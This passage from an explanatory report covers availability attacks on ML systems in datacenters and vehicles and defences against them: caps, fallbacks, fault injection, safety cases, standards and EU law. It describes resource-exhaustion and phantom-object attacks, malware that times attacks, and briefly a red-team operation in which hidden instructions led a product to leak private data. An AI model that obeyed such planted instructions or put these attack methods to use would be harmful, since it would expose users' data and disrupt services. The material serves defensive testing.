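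Each device has an allowance, which engineers call a token bucket. The bucket holds up to *B* tokens and gains *R* more each second, and each image sent to the cloud uses one. In *W* seconds, a device can therefore send at most

B + R × W

images. With a bucket of 5 and a refill rate of 2 a second, this comes to 25 images in 10 seconds.

An attacker with 100 accounts could still send 2,500 images. Bounded Escalation therefore reserves part of the queue for devices that have proved their identity and processes their images first. An optional second bucket limits all the other devices together. In the experiments, it held 20 tokens and gained about 15 a second, so these devices could send at most about 170 images in 10 seconds, however many accounts the attacker had.

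In a simulated flood from many accounts, reported in Gu and colleagues' survey, this shared limit cut the 99th-percentile response time for harmless requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the cloud rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from unidentified devices, compared with 2.8% without the shared limit.

A rejected request still gets an answer, because the device has already made its own prediction and falls back on it. These predictions are less accurate, so overall accuracy for harmless users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. That loss may be acceptable in an app that sorts holiday photos, but the operator of safety cameras should make sure that every camera can prove its identity. Even then, the design doesn't protect against stolen credentials, which the Azure red team assumed an attacker could get.

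### Checks on allocation decisions

The sanity checks that Anderson recommended after the Azure exercise are also admission caps, applied to a host.

In the earlier example, a 32-core host had 20 cores in use, and an attacker requested ten containers of up to 4 cores each. Suppose a fixed rule caps existing use plus the full limits of new containers at 40 cores. The host then accepts only five of the ten. If those five use their full limits, the existing containers get 16 cores, or 80% of what they need. Without the rule, they would get fewer than 11.

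The rule wastes capacity even when nobody attacks. If ten harmless containers really would use 1 core each, the host rejects five of them unnecessarily. The provider can raise the limit to waste less capacity, but a higher limit also lets an attacker do more damage.

A provider can also ignore low-confidence predictions, as Azure's power system and Coach do. This helps only if confidence is low when the model is wrong. An attacker can look for requests that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

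Google's lifetime model repeatedly updates its predictions to correct errors after placement. Ling and colleagues compare this with an earlier system that kept its first prediction for each VM. That system's best algorithm worked well with perfect predictions but got much worse as accuracy fell, so the deployed version used a less efficient algorithm that tolerated errors better. Updating the predictions lets Google tolerate errors without giving up as much efficiency. This approach suits errors that take hours or days to cause trouble, but a host that runs out of memory within minutes needs something like Coach's checks every 20 seconds.

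### Controllers that learn while they work

Some autoscalers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns from a score, called the reward. The program makes mistakes as it learns, so training it on a live service is risky.

In *AWARE*, Qiu, Mao and colleagues compared a learning autoscaler with a conventional rule-based one on a small cluster running 16 types of workload. They counted how often each missed its service targets, such as answering 99% of requests within 100 milliseconds. The learning autoscaler missed them about 56 times as often as the rule-based one during its first 100 training episodes, and still about 10 times as often in episodes 301 to 400. After training, moving it to a different workload cut its reward by 46% on average, and it needed around 230 more episodes to recover.

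AWARE, the system they built, has three safeguards:

- A conventional autoscaler guides the learning one until the learning one earns an equally high reward.
- A monitor tracks recent rewards and starts retraining if they fall too low or vary too much.
- A second model recognises similarities between workloads, so that the autoscaler adapts to a new one 5.5 times faster than with the previous method.

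The guidance reduced the number of missed targets during training by a factor of 16.9.

The learning autoscaler could take over while still missing its latency target, because the reward used to decide the switch combines quality of service with efficient use of machines. With equal weights and two resources, the reward is the service score plus the average utilization. Suppose the conventional autoscaler meets its 100-millisecond target, for a service score of 1, and uses 40% of its resources, so its reward is 1.4. The learning autoscaler takes 125 milliseconds, for a service score of 0.8, but uses 60% of its resources. Its reward is also 1.4, so it would qualify to take over. An operator could avoid this by comparing the service scores separately.

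Microsoft researchers presented SOL in 2022 as a framework for machine-learning programs that run on individual Azure servers. One such program predicts how many of a VM's processor cores will be idle, so that the server can lend them to other work. SOL handles each of three kinds of fault differently.

SOL discards measurements that fail checks written by the program's developer. It also compares the model's predictions with what happened and uses a safe default if they are too inaccurate. It runs the part of the program that acts separately from the part that learns, so if no fresh prediction arrives in time, the acting part can still do something safe, such as returning the borrowed cores.

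SOL also monitors the outcome. If VMs start waiting for processor time, the program returns their cores regardless of what the model predicts. This may be the most useful check, because it can catch a fault that the designers didn't foresee.

### Google's cooling controller

Servers shut down if they get too hot, so a controller that manages a datacenter's cooling can affect every customer in the building. Google and DeepMind described one in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). It worked in layers:

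1. Every five minutes, the controller collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different cooling settings would affect energy use.
2. The controller, which ran in the cloud, ruled out settings it had low confidence in and any that broke the operators' safety limits.
3. It sent the best remaining settings to the datacenter, where the local control system checked them against its own limits.
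4. If the controller broke a safety limit or the operators switched it off, the datacenter went back to its conventional fixed rules.

The local check matters because it still works if the cloud controller is faulty. The fallback also depends on very little. Fixed rules had cooled datacenters for years, so returning to them wastes some energy but doesn't interrupt the service. Waymo's fallback, in contrast, depended on people having time to answer.

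The controller saved around 30% of cooling energy on average. Google's operators had restricted it to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings in exchange for greater reliability. The two companies later tried a similar approach at two commercial sites outside Google and saved about 9% and 13%, according to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

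### Training and filtering

The defences so far are based on the assumption that a model may receive a harmful input. Researchers have also tried to make such inputs harmless by changing the model or cleaning the input first.

Adversarial training, which protected the simulated fog dispatcher, has also been tested on a language model that can skip its later layers on easy text, according to Gu and colleagues' survey. An attack raised the average number of layers the model used to 11.5, and adversarial training brought this back to between 6.1 and 6.4, about the normal level. The training also reduced accuracy on ordinary text by 8 to 18 percentage points. That loss occurs even when no one attacks the model, and few operators would accept it to prevent an occasional delay.

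Defenses have worked better for some camera software. Adversarial training raised one detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second on a small Nvidia computer. For another detector, resizing each image by a random amount cut the time spent under attack on non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate detections, by up to 90%.

Filters like this may stop working once attackers know about them. GateDrain tested twelve filters, including image compression and added noise, against an attacker who accounted for the filter. All twelve failed, and the devices again sent at least 99.8% of the altered images to the cloud.

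Attack detectors have the same weakness. The survey reports that ReasoningBomb, the attack on reasoning models, got past three kinds of detector in more than 98% of attempts. A cap doesn't depend on detecting attacks, so an attacker can't evade it in this way, but it also limits honest users with unusually demanding requests.

### Defending a whole pipeline

In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested common operating practices on a traffic-monitoring system. A detector finds people and vehicles in each image, then sends the people to a face recogniser and the vehicles to a licence-plate reader. Reading a plate takes about 32 times as much computation as recognising a face, so the attack makes the detector report vehicles that aren't there. Ten ordinary images led to 6 plate-reading jobs, and ten attacked images led to 9,315.

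The table shows the effect of a higher confidence threshold, batches and limited queues between the models:

| Condition | Images per second | Plate-reading jobs dropped |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.578 | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 0.006 | 0% |
| Attack, higher confidence threshold | 0.009 | 0% |
| Attack, higher threshold and batches | 0.018 | 0% |
| Attack, batches and limited queues | 0.354 | 96.7% |
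| Attack, all three | 0.396 | 96.4% |

The confidence threshold did little because the attack produces high-confidence phantoms. Limiting the queues restored more than half of the normal speed, but only by dropping nearly all the jobs. An operator who watched only images per second would think the system had largely recovered.

Li and colleagues conclude that such a system would fail to record 96% of passing vehicles during an attack. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because every image had been attacked and almost all the dropped jobs must have been for phantoms. A real vehicle's chance of being recorded would depend on whether the queue had room when its job arrived.

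The defences also worked better when attacked images were rare. With one attacked image in every hundred, the undefended system slowed from 0.66 images a second to 0.32. Using the threshold and batches together, without limited queues, raised this to 0.69. With ten attacked images in every hundred, the same combination reached only 0.11. Li and colleagues suggest giving each route through the system its own work budget, so that a flood of phantom vehicles can't use up the computation meant for faces.

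No defence in Gu and colleagues' survey has been shown to limit an attack's effect across a whole system, from the first model to an outcome such as missed deadlines. TrackShield comes closest, since its tests measured deadlines for the whole pipeline, but it guarantees a limit only for the matching step.

Capping each stage separately may not keep the whole system within its deadline. Suppose five stages normally take 5 milliseconds each and have caps that keep each one under 10. An attacker who pushes every stage close to its cap can make the total nearly 50 milliseconds, which misses a 40-millisecond deadline without any stage exceeding its limit. Tightening the caps until the worst cases add up to less than 40 may still not be enough, because the caps limit the number of boxes, tracks or tokens, and each of these can take longer to process if the processor overheats or other programs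 are using the same memory.

The survey also found no defence that had held up against an attacker who knew about it and adapted. TrackShield's caps would still limit the number of pairs in the matching step, but the attacker could target a step the caps don't cover, such as the appearance network that took 10.85 seconds.

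## Testing a deployment for availability failures

A cap or fallback that worked in a laboratory may not work in an operator's own system, where the hardware, load and deadlines differ, so the operator has to test it there. A sensible assessment has six steps: naming the outcome that must not happen, tracing which actions wait for a prediction, listing who can influence that prediction, attacking or breaking the system, measuring what happens to the service or vehicle, and testing again after changes.

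Two hypothetical deployments illustrate each step. The first is a scheduler that places customers' VMs on oversubscribed hosts based on predictions of each VM's memory needs. One customer is a hospital. The second is a car's camera system with a detector, a tracker and a deadline of 33 milliseconds per frame.

### Start with the outcome

Microsoft has a team that attacks the company's own AI products. The team first asks what harm a product could cause, then works backwards to how someone could cause it (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). A team that starts from a list of attacks may spend weeks on one that can't cause harm.

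The outcome should include a number, because otherwise people can argue about whether the system failed. For the scheduler, the outcome might be that the hospital's VM runs short of memory for more than a minute. For the car, it might be that the brakes engage more than half a second after a pedestrian comes into view.

The next step is to trace what has to happen within that time. Suppose the car's planning takes 100 milliseconds and its brakes take 150 to respond, which leaves 250 for perception. The tracker reports a new object only after it has appeared in three consecutive frames, and waiting for the third frame takes 67 milliseconds. The software then has about 180 milliseconds to process that frame. It normally needs 25 milliseconds, including 2.5 for tracking.

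By the deadline formula given earlier, the tracker would have to slow down about 64-fold to make a single result too late, but a fivefold slowdown is enough if it lasts. Each frame then takes 35 milliseconds and adds 2 to the backlog, so the car exceeds its half-second limit after about two and a half seconds, which a one-second test would miss.

The scheduler needs the prediction only to place the VM, but the VM depends on that prediction for as long as it runs. If the host runs short of memory, other software has to detect the shortage and free some. The operator should also trace what that software needs, such as spare memory, a working disk and a network connection.

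### List who can influence the prediction

Security engineers call this step threat modelling, and two public references help with it. NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, the stage of the model's life when the attack happens, and what the attacker knows and controls. MITRE ATLAS divides an attack into stages called tactics, such as gaining access to a model, and lists the techniques attackers use at each stage.

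Bullwinkel and colleagues link their attacks to ATLAS where they can. For each one, they also record the system, the person acting, the weakness and the impact. That person may be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. Neither reference lists all the ordinary faults that can have the same effect, so the operator has to add those:

| Source of trouble | VM scheduler | Car's camera system |
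|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | A customer moves a nightly job to the daytime | The car reaches a crowded junction |
| Outsider | A customer keeps VMs idle for weeks, then uses them fully | Someone projects a pattern onto a wall |
| Insider or stolen password | Someone reads the training data, as the Azure red team did | Someone alters the model before an update |
| Broken equipment | A host stops reporting its memory use | The processor overheats and slows down |

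Gu and colleagues also recommend stating how much the attacker knows. A tester with full access to the model is more likely to find the worst case, while one with only an outsider's access gives a better idea of how easily an outsider could cause it. The two sets of results can differ so much that the operator should report them separately.

### Try the simple attacks first

Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as attacks that require detailed calculations on the model, and sometimes better. The team also combines techniques. In one operation, it found a weakness that a test of the model alone would have missed. It used hidden instructions to discover a product's internal functions, had the product write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private data.

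A red team testing the scheduler might begin by renting 20 VMs that all get busy at noon, before spending time on a copy of the model. A red team testing the car might try a large poster of a crowd before designing a special pattern.

Microsoft's lessons come from testing generative AI products, mostly for security holes and harmful content. They are good advice on how to organise a test, but they don't show which attacks would work on a scheduler or a car.

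### Break parts on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately triggering faults to see how a system responds. *FINJ* (2018), which presents a fault-injection tool for supercomputers, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is abnormal behaviour in hardware or software. It may lead to an error, which is an illegal state of the system, and the error may lead to a failure, which is an interruption of service.

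Some internet companies inject faults into live services, a practice known as chaos engineering. In *Assessing Dependability of Emergent Large-Scale Autonomous Systems in the Wild*, Jha (2021) warns that this would be extremely dangerous with self-driving cars. He recommends testing the complete system, with its real hardware and software, in a controlled environment. He also argues that testing the model alone is misleading, because the rest of the vehicle compensates for many of the model's errors.

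An earlier study by his group at the University of Illinois, with researchers from Nvidia, supports this. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo driving software in simulated traffic. They defined a car's safety margin as

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needed 25 metres to stop and the pedestrian was 30 metres ahead. Its margin of 5 metres would disappear after a delay of 0.25 seconds. With the pedestrian 60 metres ahead, the car could lose 1.75 seconds.

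About 5,000 random fault injections over several weeks caused no hazard, which the researchers defined as the car coming within 1 metre of an obstacle or drifting more than 0.8 metres from the lane centre. A new frame usually replaced a wrong value before the car could react to it, and data from other sensors also helped prevent hazards.

They then trained a statistical model to predict which faults would turn a positive margin negative. The model covered 41 types of fault, such as a throttle stuck at maximum or an obstacle that disappears, in each of the 2,400 frames of a driving scenario, for a total of 98,400 possible faults per scenario. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days. Across three scenarios, the model selected 561 faults in under four hours. Simulating these took about 54 hours, and 460 of them caused a hazard, nearly always an accident involving a pedestrian.

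The dangerous faults occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 frames, typically when the software first detected a pedestrian or when the car began to brake.

The comparison with random testing isn't entirely fair. The random tests included 2,400 faults in the GPU running Nvidia's software, while the targeted search changed the outputs of modules in Baidu's software. Nobody simulated the faults that the model didn't select, so the number of hazards it missed is unknown.

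In 7.35% of Jha and colleagues' GPU tests, about 176 runs, the driving software crashed or hung. This is their most interesting result for availability, but they set it aside. They expected backup systems to handle these failures but didn't test any. They also changed values without delaying them. The operator of the example car could use the same kind of search to find the frames with the smallest margins, then delay the list of objects by 0.2 seconds at those frames.

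Timing also matters in an attack. *AI-Driven Methods for Resiliency and Security Assessment* (Cui, 2021) describes RoboTack, experimental malware that uses a model to choose when to attack. RoboTack caused emergency braking in 75.2% of runs and accidents in 52.7%.

### Break something during the recovery

The Illinois group also injected faults into Cielo, a US supercomputer with 8,944 compute nodes, shortly before its retirement. *Understanding Fault Scenarios and Impacts through Fault Injection Experiments in Cielo* (Formicola, Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes the tests. The faults were in hardware and involved no machine learning, but a datacenter scheduler depends on similar automatic repairs. When Cielo lost a network connection, it calculated new routes, paused traffic across the whole machine while it installed them, and then resumed traffic.

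The researchers ran eight communication-heavy programs on Cielo and broke parts of it in 18 experiments:

| What they broke | Experiments | Automatic recoveries | Recoveries that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One network link | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| All the links in one connection, in sequence | 4 | 15 | 6 |
| All the links in two connections, in sequence | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| A blade, which holds four nodes | 4 | 5 | 0 |

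All 11 failed recoveries occurred in the tests that broke several links in sequence. If another link fails during a recovery, Cielo abandons that recovery and begins again. A test that breaks one part and waits for the repair would never show this problem.

In one experiment, the last recovery was reported as successful although the network was deadlocked, with no traffic getting through. Cielo had no way to notify the programs or the software that assigns work to nodes. The researchers also lost some of their measurements because they collected them over the network they were breaking. They don't claim statistical significance for so few experiments, but the result shows that a failed recovery can be reported as successful.

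To test the example scheduler, the operator could cause a memory shortage on one host and then disconnect another while the first is recovering. The operator should count the recovery as complete only when a VM on the affected host can do useful work again, regardless of what the status page shows, and should send the measurements over a separate network.

### Load and failover tests

A load test increases demand until the service no longer meets its target. Waiting times rise steeply as a server nears capacity, so an attack that is harmless at low load may cause an outage at peak load. The operator should therefore repeat each attack at the highest expected load.

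In a failover test, engineers switch off a component and check whether its backup takes over. They could run the car at 20 metres per second on a test track, shut down the camera software, and see whether the backup stops the car in its lane.

The scheduler's fallback is to reserve the full amount of memory that each customer requests. Suppose its hosts have 48,000 GB free, customers request 1,000 new VMs an hour with 32 GB each, and no VMs shut down. With predictions, the scheduler reserves 16 GB per VM and has room for three hours of requests. Without predictions, it runs out of memory after an hour and a half. A ten-minute failover test would pass, but a two-hour failure of the prediction service would force the provider to turn customers away.

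### Search for the most expensive inputs

Ordinary test images may not include the ones that make a model slowest. *DeepPerform* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that generates such images for networks that skip layers or stop early on easy inputs. The program trains one neural network to make small alterations that increase computation and another to recognise altered images, so that the changes stay hard to notice. After training, it produces a test image in 6–10 milliseconds. In tests on five combinations of model and dataset, its images increased the number of arithmetic operations by up to 552%.

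The program is designed to increase the number of operations because running time and energy use are harder to measure reliably. Chen and colleagues checked this choice on a small Nvidia computer. The correlation between operations and running time on the GPU was 0.99 for one model but 0.48 for another, so for the second model the number of operations explained less than a quarter of the variation in time. An operator should therefore rerun the generated images on the vehicle's own computer and measure the running time.

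Even unaltered images varied a lot in how much processing they needed. With one model, the highest operation count for an image was 4.5 times the average, but the longest GPU time was 16 times the average.

The researchers also tested randomly altered images on a phone. A battery charge that would last for 10,000 ordinary images ran out after 3,576 to 6,332 altered ones, depending on the model. Since the alterations were random, noise from a faulty camera might have a similar effect.

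DeepPerform would help test the example car's detector only if the detector can skip some of its work. Testing the tracker requires a different search, for patterns that create many phantom objects. The equivalent test for the scheduler searches combinations of valid requests for the one that causes the worst memory shortage on a host.

### What to measure

Gu and colleagues recommend measuring the effect on the whole system as well as the slowdown of one part. Their main measures could apply to the two examples as follows:

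| Measure | VM scheduler | Car's camera system |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in deadline misses | Share of shortages lasting over a minute, minus the normal share | Share of frames taking over 33 ms, minus the normal share |
| Lateness | Time beyond the minute | Time beyond 33 ms |
| Longest run of misses | Most late repairs in a row on one host | Most late frames in a row |
| P99 for harmless users | P99 response time for other customers' requests | Relevant only if cars share a remote server |
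| Useful throughput | Requests that customers' programs complete each second | Frames each second that give a usable list of objects |
| Recovery time | Time until other VMs return to normal speed | Time until the list of objects is up to date |
| Attacker cost | Rent and accounts, including failed attempts | Equipment and design time, including failed attempts |

Testers should report the rise in misses as a difference, not a ratio. An increase in the share of late frames from 0.01% to 1% is 100-fold, while a much worse increase from 20% to 60% is only threefold. The ratio is also undefined if no frames were late before the attack.

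Average latency can hide missed deadlines. Suppose 950 frames take 25 milliseconds each and 50 take 150. The average, about 31 milliseconds, is within the deadline, but at least 50 frames are late. The car can probably rely on earlier frames if the late ones are scattered, but if they are consecutive, the software needs 7.5 seconds to process them, and the car travels 150 metres in that time. Jha and colleagues saw a similar difference with wrong values. Random single faults did no harm, but 20 faulty throttle commands were enough to make Apollo's car unsafe.

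Accuracy can also be misleading because it doesn't account for delays or for how errors are distributed across hosts. Engineers usually measure a detector's accuracy on stored images, where it doesn't matter how long each detection takes. The scheduler's predictions might be right for 99% of 100,000 VMs and wrong for 1,000. If each of those 1,000 VMs is on a different host, the spare memory may cover all the errors. If an attacker puts ten of them on each of 100 hosts, all 100 hosts may run short of memory, although the accuracy is the same.

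The resources an attack requires indicate how likely it is, but Gu and colleagues caution against using them to dismiss a danger to life. Someone who wants to hurt a particular passenger may be willing to use a lot of resources to delay one car. They also point out that timing one attack image 1,000 times doesn't count as 1,000 attacks, because it measures how much the hardware's speed varies, not how often a new image would succeed.

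### Why a test without failures proves little

Jha and colleagues' targeted search found 460 hazards among 295,200 possible faults, or about 1 in 640. A tester who tried 100 of those faults at random would have had an 86% chance of finding none. Finding no failures in a small random test is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Larger tests give stronger evidence, but they can't rule out missed deadlines. If 3,000 independent frames all meet the deadline, the statistical rule of three puts the true miss rate below about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At 30 frames a second, this still allows a late frame about every 33 seconds. Frames from one video aren't independent, which weakens the evidence further. The rule also assumes that future frames will resemble the tested ones, but an attacker will try to produce frames that differ.

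To guarantee that a task finishes on time, engineers need its worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest it can take with any permitted input and in any state of the hardware. They have to derive an upper limit on the WCET by analysis. The slowest time measured in testing is only a lower limit, because an untested input may take longer. Gu and colleagues note that this analysis is especially difficult on GPUs, whose speed depends on temperature, memory traffic and other programs. A limit that assumes ordinary inputs is also unsafe if an attacker can choose the input.

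Admission caps make the analysis easier. If a tracker never compares more than 564 pairs of objects in a frame, engineers have to find the longest time that 564 comparisons can take, rather than hundreds of thousands. They still need to add the time for every step the cap doesn't cover. Without such an analysis, the test results in a safety case are evidence about the tested conditions, but they don't prove that the car will always react in time.

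### Test again after changes

A new model, a different processor, more oversubscription or growth in the size of the deployment can all make old test results invalid. Waymo's cars sent requests for human help under the same rule for years, but the rule failed when a large fleet needed help at once. An operator should therefore repeat load tests regularly, even if the software hasn't changed.

The red team has to design new attack images after an update to the detector. In the EVADE tests, attacks designed for one version of a detector didn't work on another, so a new version might pass simply because the old images were made for its predecessor. Retraining the scheduler's model may similarly correct the errors that the team exploited and introduce others.

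Known dangerous scenes are still worth keeping to check whether the old hazards remain after a software update. At the speed of Jha and colleagues' simulator, rerunning all 460 hazardous faults would take about two days, which is practical before a major release. To find new hazards, the operator would also have to retrain the statistical model on the updated software and repeat the search.

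## Safety cases, standards and law

An operator who has tested a deployment still has to convince others, such as a regulator or an insurer, that it is safe enough to use. One way is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, and developers of autonomous vehicles have adopted them too.

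### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim in a safety case is a statement that someone could prove wrong. The evidence includes test results, calculations and operating records, and the argument explains why they support the claim. Engineers usually break a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test.

Suppose the operator of the example car claims that, at up to 20 metres per second on a dry or wet road, a late list of objects leads to a safe stop. The argument might depend on four narrower claims:

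| Narrower claim | Evidence | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor notices the missing list and starts the backup within 0.2 seconds of the deadline | Tests that delay the list on the car's own computer | The monitor shares the overloaded processor and is late too |
| The backup radar detects anything in the lane up to 80 metres ahead | Track tests with the camera software switched off | One power fault disables both the camera software and the radar |
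| The car can stop within 80 metres | Braking tests | The road is icy |
| A stopped car is less dangerous than one that keeps driving | Crash records for the roads it uses | The car stops just beyond the top of a hill |

The car travels 4 metres in the 0.2 seconds before the backup takes over and 3 metres in the 0.15 seconds its brakes take to respond. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 50 metres, so it stops after 57 of the 80 metres available. On ice, where it might manage only 2 metres per second squared, it would need 107 metres, so the operator also has to show that the car slows down or stays parked in icy weather.

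Even if all four claims are true, the car may still be unsafe, because the claims cover only a list that arrives late. If the list arrives on time but almost empty, as it could with TrackShield, the monitor would not trigger the fallback. The argument also doesn't cover an attacker who wants the car to stop, because triggering the fallback wouldn't make any of the claims false.

Engineers can also miss such gaps because they already believe the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire hazard. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

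### AMLAS and the machine-learning part

The example treats the camera's model as a box that is either on time or late. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York developed a method for examining what is inside, which they describe in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. The method, AMLAS, has six stages, and each contributes a part of the safety case:

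1. Engineers describe the vehicle, where it will drive and which safety requirements depend on the model.
2. They turn those into requirements for the model itself, such as the share of pedestrians it must find and the lighting in which it must find them.
3. They show that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements.
4. They train the model and justify their design choices.
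5. They verify the model with data that its developers didn't use.
6. They install the model in the vehicle, test the two together and plan for the model's mistakes.

AMLAS requires engineers to specify a model's performance and its robustness to varied inputs, but its worked examples of both mostly concern accuracy. Engineers can easily leave out a deadline, which has to come from the vehicle's safety requirements. If they require the detector to deliver its bounding boxes within 20 milliseconds for images with up to 300 objects, the data in the third stage has to include very crowded scenes. Verification has to run on the car's own computer, because the delay would not show up on a fast server. In the last stage, the engineers have to decide what the car does if the detector misses the deadline.

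AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, and a tracker is often ordinary code. In the TrackFlood tests, the detector's running time hardly changed while the tracker missed its deadlines, so an AMLAS argument about the detector could have been complete and correct without revealing the problem. Engineers would have had to find it in the first stage of AMLAS, by asking how the detector's output affects the software that receives it, or in a safety case for the whole vehicle.

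### What the vehicle standards require

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software in road vehicles. Its main timing concept is the fault-tolerant time interval, the time between a fault and the harm it could cause if nothing intervened. The car has to detect the fault and respond within that interval. If a frozen camera could lead to a crash after 0.5 seconds and the car needs 0.2 seconds to detect the fault, it has 0.3 seconds left to respond.

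ISO 26262 allows a limited period of emergency operation, such as driving on radar alone, until the car reaches a safe state, because no car can stop from 20 metres per second in 0.3 seconds. It also requires developers to consider whether one program could block another from the processor, which matters if an entertainment app shares hardware with the braking software.

A crowded junction can slow a car's tracker even when everything works as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers this kind of hazard, which arises when the design isn't good enough for the situation. It requires developers to search for conditions that could trigger harm, then improve the function or restrict it, for example by lowering the car's speed in crowds. If someone projects phantom objects onto a wall, the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) also applies. The tracker may be 200 milliseconds late in all these cases,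 and if a company has a separate team for each standard, every team could assume that another is responsible for the deadline.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. It covers safety requirements, data, testing, monitoring after release, and the argument that the components are safe. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

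UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists topics the case must address, including timing, degraded operation and faults in the fallback. It also requires an independent assessment, and measurements during operation that would reveal a false claim in the safety case. For the example car, the operator might count how often the backup takes over and how often it fails to do so within 0.2 seconds.

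None of these five standards sets a deadline in milliseconds. That is sensible, since the right deadline depends on the vehicle's speed and brakes, but it means a company can follow the process and still choose a deadline that is too long.

### AI in industrial control systems

Datacenters also contain operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, generators and cooling units. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators to learn how AI can fail, use it in OT only where the benefit justifies the risk, govern and test it, maintain human oversight, and ensure that it can fail safely.

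The agencies advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in OT. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system a permanent way back in. Google's 2018 cooling controller, with its local checks and fixed-rule fallback, was consistent with much of this advice, but it depended on an incoming connection because it sent its settings into the building from the cloud.

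The guidance is voluntary. It suits cooling and power equipment well, but a program that places virtual machines would normally fall outside operational technology (OT) because it controls only software.

### The EU AI Act and datacenters

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes detailed duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include systems used as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, a term that includes cloud and datacenter services. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the European Commission's draft guidelines also require the organisation using the system to have been designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same system would then be high-risk at a cloud provider with that designation but not at one without it.

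Recital 55 of the Act, reprinted by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, defines a safety component of critical infrastructure as one that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety or their property, but that the infrastructure can function without. The recital gives fire alarm control in a cloud datacenter as an example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

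In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the EU's general definition of a safety component. Under its recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The amended Article 6, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used solely for performance optimisation or service efficiency, without a safety purpose, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

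### Is an allocator a safety component?

A provider uses an allocator to fit more VMs onto its hosts, which is performance optimisation. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page of examples also suggests that this use is not high-risk. It classifies fire alarm control in a cloud datacenter as high-risk, but not systems that predict network load or adapt a network to customers' needs. An allocator that predicts memory use is much more similar to a system that predicts network load than to one that controls fire alarms.

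The exception for dangerous failures provides the best argument on the other side. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the exception can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. Suppose an ambulance dispatch service runs on an oversubscribed host, the memory forecast is too low, and the service stops for ten minutes. Someone could die, and the forecast would be part of the cause.

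This argument has two weaknesses. First, Recital 55 describes components that the infrastructure can function without, but a cloud can't place any VMs without an allocator. Second, the Commission looks for a direct link between a failure and the harm. In one of its examples, it accepts that a faulty forecast of electricity grid imbalances can affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but it doesn't classify the forecasting system as high-risk because the link is indirect. The link between a faulty memory forecast and a delayed ambulance is at least as indirect.

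An ordinary allocator is therefore probably outside the high-risk category. Other datacenter systems are harder to place, and apart from the first two rows, these answers are inferences from the text and the examples:

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm control | Yes | The Commission's own example |
| Prediction of network load | No | The Commission's own example |
| Allocator in a general-purpose cloud | Probably not | It optimises capacity, and any harm is indirect |
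| Model that picks which VMs to slow when power is short | Probably not | Hardware protects the circuit breaker even if the model is wrong |
| Cooling controller with independent local limits | Probably not | It saves energy, and another system enforces safety |
| Allocator for a cloud that runs only emergency services, with no spare capacity | Unclear | A failure could endanger people quickly |

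The Commission's line between high-risk systems and others isn't always clear. It classifies one system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk because the system supports decisions on functions such as load distribution and shutdown. Another anomaly detector, whose output a human operator checks, is not high-risk because it only informs decisions. An operator with a similar tool could argue for either classification.

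The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, are also not final. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The draft states that the guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could give more weight to the exception for dangerous failures, whose wording doesn't require the danger to be direct. But William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* reports that the Commission has resisted pressure to interpret the category broadly, so the final guidelines seem unlikely to include ordinary allocators.

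### What Article 15 would require

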